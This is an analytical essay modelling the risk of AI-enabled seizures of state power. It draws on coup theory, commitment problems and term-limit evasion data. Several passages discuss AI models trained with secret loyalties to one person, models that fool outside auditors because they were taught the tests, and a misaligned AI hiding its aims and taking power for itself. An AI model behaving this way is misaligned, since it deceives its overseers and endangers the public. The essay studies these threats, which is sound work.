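N is now the amount of progress during the window, in whatever units we choose, and μ is the hazard per unit. Suppose the 16% risk comes from the progress expected over five years. If automated research compresses that progress into one year, the risk for that year is 16% rather than 3.4%. If the same progress takes twenty years, the total risk is still 16%. With progress in place of calendar time, the hazard model gives the same estimate as the one-shot model in every row of the table.

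Risk can also be measured per decision. An executive who might plant a secret loyalty gets a new chance with each model the company trains, and a president gets one with each ministry that switches to AI. If five such decisions carry a total risk of 16%, that total is the same in the formula whether they take one year or twenty.

I think this reply shows that a short window isn't necessarily a safe one. A forecaster who applies a yearly rate to a period of very fast progress needs a reason to think the danger depends on calendar time, and historical coup rates don't provide one, because the speed of AI progress didn't affect them. But the reply doesn't reconcile the two models, because it changes what counts as a trial without showing that the trials are independent. Five training runs in one year probably involve the same chief executive, engineers and laws, so an executive who refuses at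 the first will probably refuse at the fifth. Decisions made closer together are more alike, which is a reason to give more weight to π.

Measuring risk per unit of AI progress instead of per year can also hide delays that take calendar time. A ruler who needs robot soldiers has to wait for them to be built. An army might take years to put a new system into service, and Davidson told Filan that military contractors might have people or weaker AI systems review each design and notice obvious flaws. These delays slow plotters, but their opponents face delays too, since legislatures and courts don't speed up just because AI research has. In a short window, each unit of progress is less dangerous if plotters fall further behind it than safeguards do, and more dangerous if safeguards fall further behind. In the second case, a one-year window could be riskier than a five-year one.

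We have no record from which to estimate the right unit of time or progress for measuring the hazard, and a mistake about it would be hard to detect. If progress accelerates, a hazard that is constant per unit of progress looks like a rising hazard per year. Zhao has the same difficulty with AI agents, where a hazard that seems to rise within a task could instead arise because human working time is an imprecise measure of difficulty.

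The timing of a seizure probably depends on different things for different routes. Secret loyalties may depend mostly on training runs, while an executive coup may have to wait for an election, a war or a leader's last term in office. If half of the cumulative hazard over the five-year window comes from AI progress and half from the passing of time, the risk is 10% when the same progress takes one year and 35% when it takes twenty. If all of the hazard came from the passing of time, the risks would be 3.4% and 50%.

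## How having one chance or many changes the decision to attempt

If a plotter weighs the odds before acting, the chance of an attempt depends on the chance of success. It also depends on whether the plotter expects another opportunity, because someone with mediocre odds today may do better to wait for it.

### The lowest odds worth taking

Suppose a plotter would gain V from a successful seizure, lose C from a failed one, and gain or lose nothing by staying put. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth on average

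pV − (1 − p)C

A self-interested plotter acts when this is above zero, which means when

p > C / (V + C)

If V and C are equal, the threshold is 50%. A colonel who faces execution, and thinks that would be three times as bad as victory would be good, needs a 75% chance of success. A president for whom failure would be only a quarter as bad as success would be good needs just 20%. Davidson described something like this second case to Filan. A president who demands loyal military AI works in plain sight and claims a legitimate reason at each step, and so has less to lose than an executive who might be caught planting a secret loyalty in an AI.

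AI could also raise V. Qi (2024), in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, notes that coup leaders may break their promises to fellow plotters and often purge them afterwards, which makes people reluctant to join. A leader doesn't need to make such promises to machines, and a ruler who relies on them has fewer people to share power with.

Qi uses the same rule and treats V and C as roughly equal because nobody can measure either, which gives a threshold of 50%. Qi notes that this is close to the 49.9% success rate of coups since 1950. The match is weaker support than it looks, because the threshold is a minimum. If every plotter insisted on odds of at least 50% and judged them correctly, the average success rate would be higher than 50%. An average near 50% suggests that many plotters accept worse odds or overestimate their own. Qi allows for both, noting that plotters' estimates may differ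 from the actual rate and that some plotters act out of self-preservation.

Because of the threshold, greater ability can raise both factors of the one-shot product, the share of potential plotters who try and their success rate. Suppose V and C are equal and potential plotters' odds of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Half of them try, with an average success rate of 75%, so 37.5% of all potential plotters seize power. If AI then adds 20 percentage points to everyone's odds, capped at 100%, 70% try and about 82% of those succeed, so the share who seize power rises to 57.5%. A forecaster who raised the odds but left the share who try at 50% would get 45.5%.

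Better information can have the same effect without making anyone stronger. A plotter with a 40% chance of success won't try. If an AI adviser could tell the plotter beforehand whether the plan would work, the plotter would go ahead only in the 40% of cases where the plan works, and would succeed every time. Forethought describes a partial version, in which a head of state asks AI for technical advice on whether the army's systems are loyal enough to support a coup.

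### Waiting for better odds

In this example, V and C both equal 1, and the plotter's chance of success, p, changes from one period to the next, perhaps because of a crisis or a new defence minister. A period could be a year or one generation of AI models. At the start of each period the plotter learns p, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The plotter can make only one attempt.

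With a single chance, the threshold for attempting a seizure is a 0.5 probability of success, so the probability of an attempt is 0.50. Attempts succeed with an average probability of 0.75, so the probability of a successful seizure is 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375.

Now suppose that a plotter who waits still has the opportunity next period with probability 0.9. The remaining 0.1 covers anything that might take it away, such as new safeguards, a lost election or a serious illness. Let W be the value of the opportunity at the start of a period, before the plotter learns p. Acting is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and waiting is worth 0.9W. At the threshold, p*, the two are equal:

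2p* − 1 = 0.9W

To find W, we average over what the plotter might learn. With probability p*, the odds are below the threshold and the plotter waits, which is worth 2p* − 1 by the equation above. With probability 1 − p*, the plotter acts. The odds in those cases average (1 + p*)/2, so acting is worth p* on average. Therefore

W = p*(2p* − 1) + (1 − p*)p* = p*²

Putting this back into the first equation gives

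0.9p*² − 2p* + 1 = 0

The only solution between 0 and 1 is p* = 0.76. The plotter now needs at least a 76% chance of success and attempts a seizure in only 24% of periods, but these attempts succeed 88% of the time.

The probability that the plotter ever makes an attempt, A, is the chance of one in this period plus the chance of waiting, keeping the opportunity and attempting later:

A = 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.9 × A

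This gives A = 0.76, and the probability of an eventual seizure is 0.76 × 0.88, or about 0.67. The table repeats the calculation for shorter and longer opportunities.

| Chance of keeping the opportunity each period | Threshold | Attempt in the first period | Seizure in the first period | Eventual seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 41% | 33% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 76% | 24% | 21% | 67% |
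| 0.99 | 91% | 9% | 9% | 87% |

A longer-lasting opportunity makes a seizure less likely in the first period but more likely over the whole window. The increase comes from the extra chances, not from the plotter's patience in waiting for better odds. Patience mostly reduces the risk of a failed attempt. If the plotter kept the old threshold of 50% when the chance of keeping the opportunity was 0.9, the probability of an eventual seizure would be 68%, almost the same as with the more patient strategy, but the probability of a failed attempt would be 23% instead of 9%.

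A rate of attempts measured in one setting can be wrong for another. Plotters with a 0.9 chance of keeping the opportunity would make an attempt in 24% of periods. If they learned that the current period was their last, their chance of making an attempt would rise to 50%. Officers in the historical data could often hope for another opportunity, so their rate of attempts may be too low for a brief transformative-AI window. In the hazard model, λ can therefore depend on T, and a forecaster who shortens the window should consider raising the hazard.

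Waiting has value only if the odds change. If p stayed the same in every period, the plotter would act at once or never, and the total would be 37.5%, as in the one-shot model, however long the window lasted. Odds that rise predictably give a stronger reason to wait than odds that only fluctuate. Suppose a plotter has a 60% chance of success today, expects 90% next year as AI improves, and has an 80% chance of still being in position then. Acting now is worth 0.2, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If the plotter expected new safeguards to cut the odds to 30% instead, waiting would be worth nothing.

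### Why a closing window pushes people to act

Suppose the plotter can't lose the opportunity before a known deadline five periods away. Working backward from the last period gives thresholds of 78%, 74%, 70%, 62.5% and 50% for periods one through five. The chance of an attempt, if there has been none so far, rises from 22% in the first period to 50% in the last, and a constant-hazard model would not capture this rise.

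In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company that has automated its own workforce and built a huge industrial base faces such a deadline when the government tries to break it up as a monopoly. The chief executive orders the company's robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones and takes over the state. The executive could have done this earlier, but waiting any longer would mean losing the factories.

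A government that foresaw this might offer the executive a deal, since a fight would harm both sides. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why such deals can fail. (He is not the Powell who studied coups.) A side that is weak now but expects to become stronger has to promise its opponent at least as much as the opponent could take by force today. Once the weak side has grown strong, nothing makes it keep the promise. The opponent foresees this and uses force "while it still has the chance". This can happen even when neither side is mistaken about the other.

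The shift in power has to be large compared with the cost of fighting. In one version of the model, two sides divide a territory, fighting destroys a fraction d of its value, and waiting lowers the stronger side's chance of winning by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the stronger one attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d

If fighting destroys a fifth of the value, Δ has to be more than 25 percentage points. With a smaller shift, the two sides can reach a deal that both will keep.

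*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) applies a similar argument to coups. In its model, the poor majority sets taxes in a democracy, and the rich can respond with a coup. A coup always succeeds if enough of the rich take part, but it destroys some of everyone's income in that period. Incomes are lower in a recession, so the rich lose less by staging a coup then. The poor would like to prevent it by promising low future taxes, but they can raise taxes again once the economy recovers and the threat has passed. The rich may therefore take power during the recession. As in the worked example, a temporary advantage is a reason to act before it disappears, although here the advantage is a lower cost rather than better odds of success.

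The same reasoning explains why an elite might grant the vote. Under a dictatorship, the poor can threaten revolution only at certain times, so a generous payment during a crisis doesn't assure them of another payment later. The vote gives them that assurance because it changes who will set taxes.

Acemoglu and Robinson warn that a reform that would make coups less attractive in the long run can provoke one while it is still pending. They cite Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. An earlier version of the article (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) also cites Costa Rica after 1948 and Venezuela after 1958, where land and educational reforms may have helped democracy last. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) describes a strong military as a threat to a new democracy until it is reformed, so officers who expect reform also have a reason to act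 before it happens.

Safeguards against AI-enabled power seizure could also provoke an attempt. Suppose a legislature debates a bill to divide command of a robot army among several officials. The general who currently commands the whole army has until the bill takes effect to use it to seize power. In the worked example, one period's notice raises the chance of an immediate seizure from 21% to 37.5%. That is still much lower than the 67% chance of an eventual seizure if the legislature does nothing, and removing the opportunity without notice would reduce the chance to zero. The risk of provoking an attempt is therefore a better argument for acting quickly than for doing nothing.

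A legislature might also take units away from the general a few at a time, so that no single step is worth launching a coup to prevent. Powell describes a similar result by the political scientist James Fearon, in which two sides bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength. They never fight as long as each concession shifts power only slightly. Under a gradual approach, however, the general would keep a dangerous force for longer, with more chances for the odds of a successful coup to turn favourable.

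It is unclear how often this mechanism operates. Robert Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, concedes that the shift in power it requires seems very large, and that a side losing strength can often offset some of the loss by spending more on arms. A law that takes away someone's only army could well cause a large enough shift. The theory fits a secret plot less well, because nobody can offer a deal to an executive whose plans they know nothing about. The executive still has a reason to act before an audit, but that reason doesn't come from a failure of bargaining.

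### Rivals who may act first

The calculations so far assume that a plotter who waits too long simply goes back to ordinary life. Some plotters have worse prospects. When Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971, President Milton Obote was trying to remove him from his military command. Qi gives this as an example of a coup for self-preservation. If doing nothing would cost the plotter D, the threshold in a single-chance decision falls to

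(C − D) / (V + C)

When V and C are 1 and D is 0.5, the plotter needs only a 25% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. If doing nothing is as bad as failing, any chance of success is enough.

A rival can create this kind of pressure even if it is also acting out of fear. In Powell's model of a first strike, each side is more likely to win if it attacks first than if it is attacked first. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point out that this puts both sides in the position of a power about to decline, since a side that holds back gives its opponent the advantage. If fighting destroys a fifth of the territory's value and attacking first improves a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, no division of the territory makes both sides prefer peace to a first strike. Both would be better off with an agreement not to attack, but neither can rely on the other to keep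 it.

Suppose the 0.1 chance of losing the opportunity in each period of the worked example is now the chance that a rival seizes power, which costs the plotter 1, the same as a failed attempt. Waiting is then worth 0.9W − 0.1, and the threshold for attempting a seizure falls from 76% to 63%, so the plotter attempts one in 37% of periods instead of 24%. The plotter has a 70% chance of eventually succeeding and the rival has a 14% chance of seizing power first, so the chance that one of them seizes power is 84%.

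In a Forethought scenario, the head of a government AI project has every future system made secretly loyal to him, partly because he is afraid that Pentagon officials will turn the project's technology into weapons. He doesn't use that loyalty to take power until the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad. When Filan asked whether a president would spread loyal AI partly to stop other people's coups, Davidson agreed that this was possible but saw it as secondary to the president's main aim of centralising power.

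Rivals can still restrain one another, as companies do when they audit each other's models. But two generals who could each disable the other's robots in a surprise attack have a reason to hurry. A second powerful actor therefore makes a state safer if that actor's strength is useful mainly for blocking a seizure, but may make the state less safe if moving first gives an advantage.

### Moral restraint and loyalty to the law

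Many people would refuse to seize power however good their odds were. The simplest way to include this is to give the plotter a moral cost, M, that applies whether or not the attempt succeeds. The threshold becomes

(C + M) / (V + C)

With V and C equal to 1, a moral cost M of 0.5 raises the threshold from 50% to 75%, so a person with these scruples will still make an attempt if success is likely enough. If M is at least as large as V, an attempt isn't worth it even if success is certain. People with scruples this strong are part of the immune share in the split-population model, and neither greater ability nor more chances will change their decision.

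Restraint has been a strong protection partly because a coup has needed many people. Davidson told Filan that American military personnel are strongly opposed to breaking the law, are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues. He said President Trump had met friction from the military when he sought its help to deter protests. If a plan needs ten people who each have an even chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all ten agree is about one in a thousand. If loyal machines can replace nine of them, the chance is one in two. Automation therefore leaves the whole country depending on one person's conscience, even if it doesn't change how likely that person is to refuse.

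Loyalty to the law also protects less well where the law is unclear. Davidson thinks a robot army that obeys only the president would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text rules one out. So a president could acquire the means to seize power without doing anything plainly illegal. Moral restraint has a similar weakness, since a leader who would never order an outright coup may still take a series of small steps, none of them wrong enough to outweigh the power it brings.

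### Fear that the AI is misaligned

The same calculation can include Filan's one-in-twenty chance that a secretly loyal AI is hiding aims of its own. Let V and C be 1, and let L be the plotter's loss if the seizure works but the AI then takes power for itself. If L is 1, the threshold rises only from 50% to 53%. If L is 10, it rises to 69%, and if L is 19 or more, no chance of success is high enough to justify an attempt. So how much this risk deters the plotter depends heavily on how bad they think an AI takeover would be.

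Davidson gave several reasons to expect less fear than this. An AI that can fool outside auditors because the company has taught it their tests may be unable to fool more sophisticated tests that the company has kept from it. He also expected secret loyalties to become feasible before AI can hide its own aims unaided, since a large team of AI researchers would work on creating the loyalties, while a single system would have to hide its aims with no practice. Only the risk that the plot adds to that of an ordinary release should count. If that added risk is one percentage point instead of five, the threshold with L at 10 falls from 69% to about 53%.

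These replies weaken the deterrent without removing it, but it works only on people who have doubts. Davidson said that a president who knew the AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it a robot army, but one who wrongly believed it was loyal might go ahead. If the opportunity lasts, a plotter with doubts can also wait for better tests. Fear of misaligned AI might therefore lower the hazard in the early years but have little effect later, once people trust the systems more.

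### Leaders who never considered it

All these formulas describe somebody who is already thinking about a seizure. Forethought suggests that many people who could seize power are opportunists who would act only if they happened to be in a position to do so. Safeguards that a determined leader could remove might therefore still prevent most attempts.

Suppose an opportunist with the same changing odds doesn't think about a seizure until p is above 0.9, and then acts. With one chance, the probability of a seizure is 9.5%, far below the calculating plotter's 37.5%. With a 0.9 chance of keeping the opportunity each period, the opportunist's probability rises to 50%. The number of chances matters more for opportunists than for calculating plotters because clear opportunities are rare.

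If safeguards kept the odds of success from ever exceeding 90%, with p now spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, the opportunist would never act, but the calculating plotter with a single chance would still try 44% of the time and succeed in 31% of all cases. That plotter might also try to remove the safeguards, which an opportunist would have no reason to do.

In quiet years it would be hard to tell an opportunist from a patient plotter, since both do nothing until the odds are very good. But if they learn that their chance to seize power is about to end, the plotter accepts worse odds and may act immediately, while the opportunist, who has no plan to bring forward, does nothing unless the news gives them the idea.

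## Historical evidence on whether people with the means seize power

Opportunists, patient plotters and people who would refuse at any odds look alike until one of them acts, so we can't work out from theory how common each type is. We could find out directly by listing everyone who has had a real chance to seize a state and counting how many took it, but nobody has such a list.

### The missing denominator

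In the one-shot model, the chance of an attempt is the number of attempts divided by the number of real opportunities. Coup datasets supply only the first number, because newspapers have nothing to report when a general considers a coup and decides against it. The Cline Center has categories for successful coups, failed coups and conspiracies, but none for generals who had the troops for a coup and didn't attempt one. Powell and Thyne leave out conspiracies as well. The Center for Systemic Peace's list does include plots and alleged plots. Its compilers are confident that they have every successful coup and consider their coverage of failed attempts good, but they trust their coverage of plots much less. An opportunity that one person considered and never mentioned would be even harder to find.

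Dividing attempts by country-years doesn't solve the problem. Zhu Qi, whose rule for a plotter's threshold appeared earlier, counts 491 attempts in over 12,000 country-years, or about 4%, in an early thesis draft titled *Leadership Transitions and Survival*. Zhu argues that this low rate, together with a success rate near one-half, suggests that plotters choose their moments carefully. But the low rate could also mean that hardly anyone had an opportunity.

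Suppose there are four coup attempts per hundred country-years. People then take 40% of their opportunities if a real one arises in one country-year out of ten, but only 4% if one arises every year in every country. The hazard model gives the same answer in both cases because it uses only the attempt rate. A one-shot forecaster who is certain that AI will give somebody the opportunity has to choose between 40% and 4%, and can't do so from the coup record.

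### Presidents at the end of their last term

The best substitute is a situation that forces a known person to make the decision at a known date. A president who reaches a constitutional term limit must leave office or find a way to stay, and we can observe which happens.

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, looked for every date between 2000 and August 2018 on which a term limit required a president to leave office. They found 234, in 106 countries, and wrote a memo on what happened in each country as the date approached. Because they started from the dates rather than from well-known attempts to stay in power, they also included presidents who left on time and those who tried to stay and failed. Earlier global surveys had left out the failed attempts.

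They count 60 attempts, about two-thirds of them successful. In six of the 60 the intended beneficiary was a past or future president, not the incumbent. The product is simple:

60/234 × 40/60 = 26% × 67% = 17%

So when a president reached a term limit, the limit failed to hold roughly one time in six. This is almost the same as the 16% from Davidson's two steps, but presidents tried less often than he expects of AI executives, and succeeded more often when they did.

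The paper gives the share who tried as "one-third", which doesn't match its counts. Using one-third would make the product 22%. But the number of attempts cancels out of the product, which is the number of limits that failed divided by the number that came due.

The 17% average combines regimes with very different rates. Versteeg and colleagues find that about half of leaders outside the world's strongest democracies tried to stay. If two-thirds of those attempts succeeded, about one-third of leaders in this group stayed. If all 60 attempts took place outside the strongest democracies and made up half of the cases there, those countries had about 120 term expiries, which leaves about 114 in the strongest democracies with no attempts. This split is approximate, partly because the 60 include proposals in Costa Rica and South Korea that would not have kept the sitting president in office. Even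 so, zero attempts in about 114 cases is hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 3%, if the cases are independent.

### What counts as trying, and why attempts fail

Versteeg and colleagues count a formal step, such as introducing an amendment or bringing a court case, as an attempt. For anything less formal, they require both concrete action by the president and some public unrest. They include President Frederick Chiluba of Zambia, whose supporters harassed opponents for months. He dropped the plan the day before the bill was due in parliament because he realised it might lose. They exclude Cristina Fernández de Kirchner of Argentina because she never acted on talk of a third term, even though it brought huge crowds onto the streets.

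Two of the presidents who left office show why 26% is not quite the right figure for the one-shot model. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to stay, but said he never tried because he knew it would fail. In Brazil, Lula da Silva's supporters proposed an amendment to give him a third term, and he turned it down. Both count as presidents who made no attempt, although Rawlings, by his own account, lacked the means and Lula may have had them.

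If we exclude presidents like Rawlings, the share of real opportunities that presidents took must be higher than 26%. Suppose half of the 174 cases without an attempt were hopeless. That leaves 147 real opportunities, of which presidents took 41%. The product is still 17%, because only 63% of expiries now count as opportunities. These figures are close to the reconstruction of Davidson's estimate only because we chose one-half. Nobody knows the true share of hopeless cases, so even this unusually good denominator includes both presidents who were unwilling to try and presidents who could not have succeeded.

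The sample is also biased in the other direction, because weaker leaders drop out before reaching a final term. In most countries, presidents must win re-election to reach one, so the sample probably overstates what an average head of state could manage.

None of the 60 attempts involved ignoring the constitution outright. Forty relied on amending it, and 60% of those worked. Five presidents brought in a new constitution and argued that their earlier terms no longer counted, which worked every time. Asking the courts to reinterpret the term limit worked in five cases out of six, but installing a successor the president could control, as Vladimir Putin did with Dmitry Medvedev, worked in only two out of six.

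Mass resistance was the main reason attempts failed. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their parliaments. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court to stop an attempt. Niger's tried but failed, and courts aided 30% of the successful attempts.

### The same record as a yearly rate

The 106 countries over 18.6 years make about 1,970 country-years, if we assume that all of them had limits throughout. The record then gives 3.0 attempts and 2.0 successes per hundred country-years. We can get the second figure from the one-shot product as well, because a limit came due about once every 8.4 years in each country, or 11.9 times per hundred country-years:

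0.119 × 0.256 × 0.667 = 0.020 a year

A hazard of 2.0% a year gives a probability of 9.7% over five years. The one-shot model gives about 10%, because roughly 59% of countries have an expiry in any five-year period and each expiry carries a 17% risk. The two models therefore give nearly the same probability for a country picked at random.

For a particular country, the risk that a president evades the term limit depends on when the president's last term ends. If it ends within the next five years, the risk over that period is 17%. If the president has just begun the first of two five-year terms, the risk is close to zero because the limit doesn't apply yet. A forecaster who knows these dates should use them. We don't have such dates for AI, which is a reason to spread the risk over time even if the danger really comes from a few separate decisions.

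One decision does not always settle whether a leader keeps power. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia had the constitution amended to win a second term, then tried for a third in 2010, but the court stopped him. Versteeg and colleagues count these as two attempts. They were not independent, because the same ambitious man made both, but a model that stopped after his first success would have missed that he later left office.

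More recent counts suggest that the rate has changed. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024) reports that leaders of 14 African countries had evaded term limits to stay beyond two terms. This was part of a pattern since 2015 that reversed a trend towards respecting the limits. Freedom House (2026) finds that current heads of state in at least 36 countries have changed the rules to stay in office or benefited from such a change. It lists six presidents who cleared the way in 2025 to stay longer, including those of El Salvador and Cameroon.

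These updates count the leaders who evaded term limits but not all the leaders who reached them, so they can't replace the 26%. *Undermining Democracy*, by Sert, Batista and colleagues, uses a larger panel of 428 presidential terms in Africa and Latin America, but to measure how evasion affects later elections. A term is also a different unit from an expiry, since most first terms end with the president free to run again.

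### Datasets of executive coups

Term-limit evasion is only one way for a sitting leader to take more power than the law allows. Researchers have tried to directly count such power grabs, known as executive coups, but they disagree about how to define them, as Baturo and Tolstrup (2023) complain in *Incumbent takeovers*. In Asia Times in December 2024, John Chin and Joe Wright, two political scientists behind the Colpus dataset, described a count limited to elected leaders. The table compares it with three other counts.

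| Dataset | What counts as an event | Period | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baturo and Tolstrup | A ruler significantly reduces the constraints on their own power | 1913–2019 | 279 |
| Goldsmith | A sitting leader makes a sudden, illegal power grab | 1950–2022 | 147 |
| Zhu, final thesis | A leader extends their time in office past its original limit, or tries to | 1945–2023 | 83 |
| Chin and Wright in Asia Times | An elected leader takes concrete, illegal action to stay longer or gain power | 1945–2024 | 46 |

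The datasets use similar terms but define them differently. Zhu reviewed Baturo and Tolstrup's 279 cases and found that only 50 involved an attempt to stay in office longer. Bolivia's courts approved another term for President Evo Morales in 2017, and Chin and Wright exclude him because the procedure was constitutional. Zhu counts leaders who overstay regardless of the legal procedure they use. Both lists include Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 American election.

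Most of these attempts succeed. Zhu reports 64 successes out of 83, or 77%, and Chin and Wright report more than four in five, compared with about half of ordinary coups. Zhu argues that leaders succeed more often because they already control much of the state, can move gradually and can usually find legal cover. That is plausible, but part of the difference may come from unrecorded failures. Zhu often dates an event by the passing of an amendment or a referendum, and a plan that collapsed before then, like Chiluba's, would be easy to miss. Versteeg and colleagues, who checked every expiry, found a lower success rate of 67%.

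The success rate is more stable than the number of attempts. Zhu's earlier draft had 110 attempts and 87 successes. The final version dropped a quarter of the events, but the success rate moved only from 79% to 77%. The rates for individual methods are less reliable. Zhu's table shows that all three leaders who refused to accept election results failed, while the text beside it reports one success in four.

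Over about 12,000 country-years, 83 attempts and 64 successes come to 0.7 attempts and 0.5 successes per hundred country-years. This success rate is about a quarter of the rate in the term-limit record, which covers only countries with limits and only recent decades. Goldsmith's broader count would give about 1.2 events per hundred country-years. A forecaster who multiplies a historical baseline by ten for AI can therefore get answers that differ severalfold depending on the dataset.

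Zhu also finds that democracies account for 30 of the 83 autocoups, or 36%, compared with 20% of ordinary coups. All but one of the 30 were in presidential systems. But these datasets, like the coup data, don't record how many leaders could have dissolved their legislature and chose not to.

### From term limits to AI

Only the term-limit record has a usable denominator, so its 26% and 67% are a natural starting point for the one-shot model. Several differences raise or lower the estimate, and some do both.

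Evading a term limit is a smaller event than seizing a state, which clearly lowers the estimate. Uribe's second term counts as a successful evasion, but he did not seize the Colombian state. Even leaders who go much further can lose power. Viktor Orbán, a standard example of a leader who removes checks on his power, lost an election in Hungary in April 2026, and *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (the *Journal of Democracy*, 2026) points out that such defeats are not uncommon. If only half of successful evasions led to a lasting seizure, the 17% would fall to about 9%.

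Someone attempting an AI-enabled seizure has more to gain and more to lose than a president evading term limits, and we don't know whether this makes attempts more or less likely. A successful seizure might bring almost total power for life, while evading a term limit typically brings another four or five years. But a president who fails to amend the constitution usually loses some prestige and retires, while somebody caught planting a secret loyalty in an army's robots could expect prison. The plotter's threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain, so it rises only if the loss grows faster than the gain, and we have no way to measure either.

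Lacking a lawful procedure lowers the chance of an attempt, at least for some routes. Presidents who evade limits nearly always have such a procedure, and CIVICUS's *Autocracy by legal means* (2026) notes that these moves escape the international penalties that follow coups because they go through courts and parliaments. A company executive with a secretly loyal model has no lawful procedure to use. A president who asks for loyal military AI might have one, so the reduction should be small or zero for a gradual executive coup.

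The same difference makes an AI-enabled seizure more likely to succeed. A term limit is an unusually clear rule. Everyone knows when a president's time is up, and an amendment gives the opposition something to organise against. No similar rule marks the point at which a head of state has too many obedient machines, so people who resist only once they notice may act too late.

A term limit is also a deadline, which makes plotters accept worse odds. Someone who can use AI to take power either this year or next has less reason to hurry, so the share who act at any one moment should be lower than 26%, though the share who eventually act could be higher.

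It is hard to say whether differences in motivation between political leaders and AI executives should raise or lower the estimate. Everyone in the term-limit sample had already sought and won the highest office, or taken it by force, so they were probably more interested in political power than the average person. The head of an AI company has competed for something else, and may care less about ruling a country, or may be just as ambitious and less attached to constitutional habits. The executive also starts with less ability to seize power, because a president already has command of the army and influence over the courts, while an executive has to get control of the state from outside. The 67% success rate is therefore too high for the company route unless AI makes up for that disadvantage.

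Removing the need for human supporters raises the estimate most, because obedient machines would not defect. According to Chin and Wright, most failed executive coups failed because officers and party allies defected, often during mass street protests.

We can put rough limits on this. If all 60 attempts in the term-limit record had succeeded, the product would have risen from 17% to 26%. The larger effect would come from people like Rawlings. If, as assumed earlier, half of the presidents who made no attempt had no realistic chance, then 41% of those with a chance took it. If AI guaranteed success for all 234 presidents and the same 41% acted, the product would be 41%. It could go higher, since some who had a chance probably declined only because the odds were poor. But none of this increase applies until armies, ministries and police can run without people who might refuse.

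### Restraint or lack of means in established democracies

Everything above depends on which group of countries we start from. To choose a group for the United States, we have to decide whether leaders of established democracies rarely seize power because they don't want to or because they can't.

The American presidency offers some evidence of restraint. George Washington declined a third term in 1796, and *Can a US president run for a third term?* (Osborne, 2026) recounts that his successors kept to two for nearly 150 years although no law required it. The limit became law only in 1951, after Franklin Roosevelt had won four elections. Self-interested presidents who faced no legal barrier would presumably have tested the custom more often. The roughly 114 terms in the strongest democracies that expired without the leader trying to stay also suggest restraint, since it would be odd if none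 of those leaders had been popular enough to try.

The custom of presidents leaving after two terms wasn't purely a matter of conscience. Ulysses Grant sought a third nomination in 1880 and his party refused it. A president who expects to be refused may not seek another term, so his leaving office doesn't show whether he wanted to stay. Davidson argued to 80,000 Hours that military coups have been common "when people can get away with it", and that AI could create new weaknesses in the armed forces of mature democracies. On this view, mature democracies have had few coups because of obstacles that AI may remove.

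In two recent cases, a leader tried to seize or keep power and other people stopped him. Trump pressed local officials and his vice-president to change the result of an election he had lost, but they refused. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent elite units to occupy key institutions. Within hours, all 190 members of parliament present, including 18 from his own party, voted to end it. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, sees the episode as evidence that partisan ties in the security services and polarised elites can endanger even a democracy with strong institutions.

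This fits Chin and Wright's account, which attributes the rarity of executive coups in old democracies to "democratic capital", the civic habits built up over a long democratic history. Such habits can restrain leaders, but also the officers, officials and legislators a leader would need. When a general refuses out of restraint, the president lacks the means to seize power. The two sides of the dispute can therefore both be right about the past and still disagree about AI, which would remove the need for the general without changing the president's character.

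If leaders' own restraint explains the whole record, the chance that a leader of an established democracy tries to seize power stays below about 3%, even when machines replace the soldiers. If lack of means explains it, these leaders might behave like those elsewhere, about half of whom tried. Giving the two explanations equal weight puts the chance at about a quarter, almost all of it from the second. Settling the matter would require observing a leader of an old democracy who clearly could have taken power without anyone's help, and no leader has been able to do that so far.

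## Risk from a transition and risk from time spent exposed

Before any leader can seize power without other people's help, machines have to take over the work of soldiers and officials. The danger could lie mainly in that transition, or in the years afterward, when somebody commands the machines. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the first kind of danger step risk, which comes from passing into a new condition and doesn't grow with time. He called the second kind state risk, which grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition.

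The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as its example of state risk. Unless somebody learns to deflect them, a large one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The same entry lists AI as perhaps the clearest step risk, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a reason. Total risk would jump when somebody created the first superintelligence, then probably stop rising, either because a catastrophe had happened or because the superintelligence could prevent any others.

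This reasoning doesn't apply well to seizures of power. A superintelligence that obeys one person gives that person the means to seize power, so the risk lasts as long as they could decide to do so.

State risk gives people a reason to leave a dangerous state as soon as they can. With step risk, there is no presumption for or against waiting, and a delay helps only if somebody uses it to make the step safer. Both kinds of risk are often present at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The surgery carries a step risk, and postponing it prolongs the state risk from the illness.

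A country that hasn't yet automated its army faces much less risk while it waits than Bostrom's patient does, at least from a seizure of power. Treisman's estimates of the yearly risk to American democracy were all below 1%. Waiting before the window opens therefore adds little risk of a seizure, though it may have other drawbacks, such as falling behind a foreign rival.

### Danger without a decision

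State risk resembles the hazard model, and step risk resembles the one-shot model. The resemblance is imperfect because the one-shot model includes the chance that somebody attempts a seizure, while a step risk can arise without anyone deciding to do harm. For example, engineers could lose control of a new AI system they built with good intentions.

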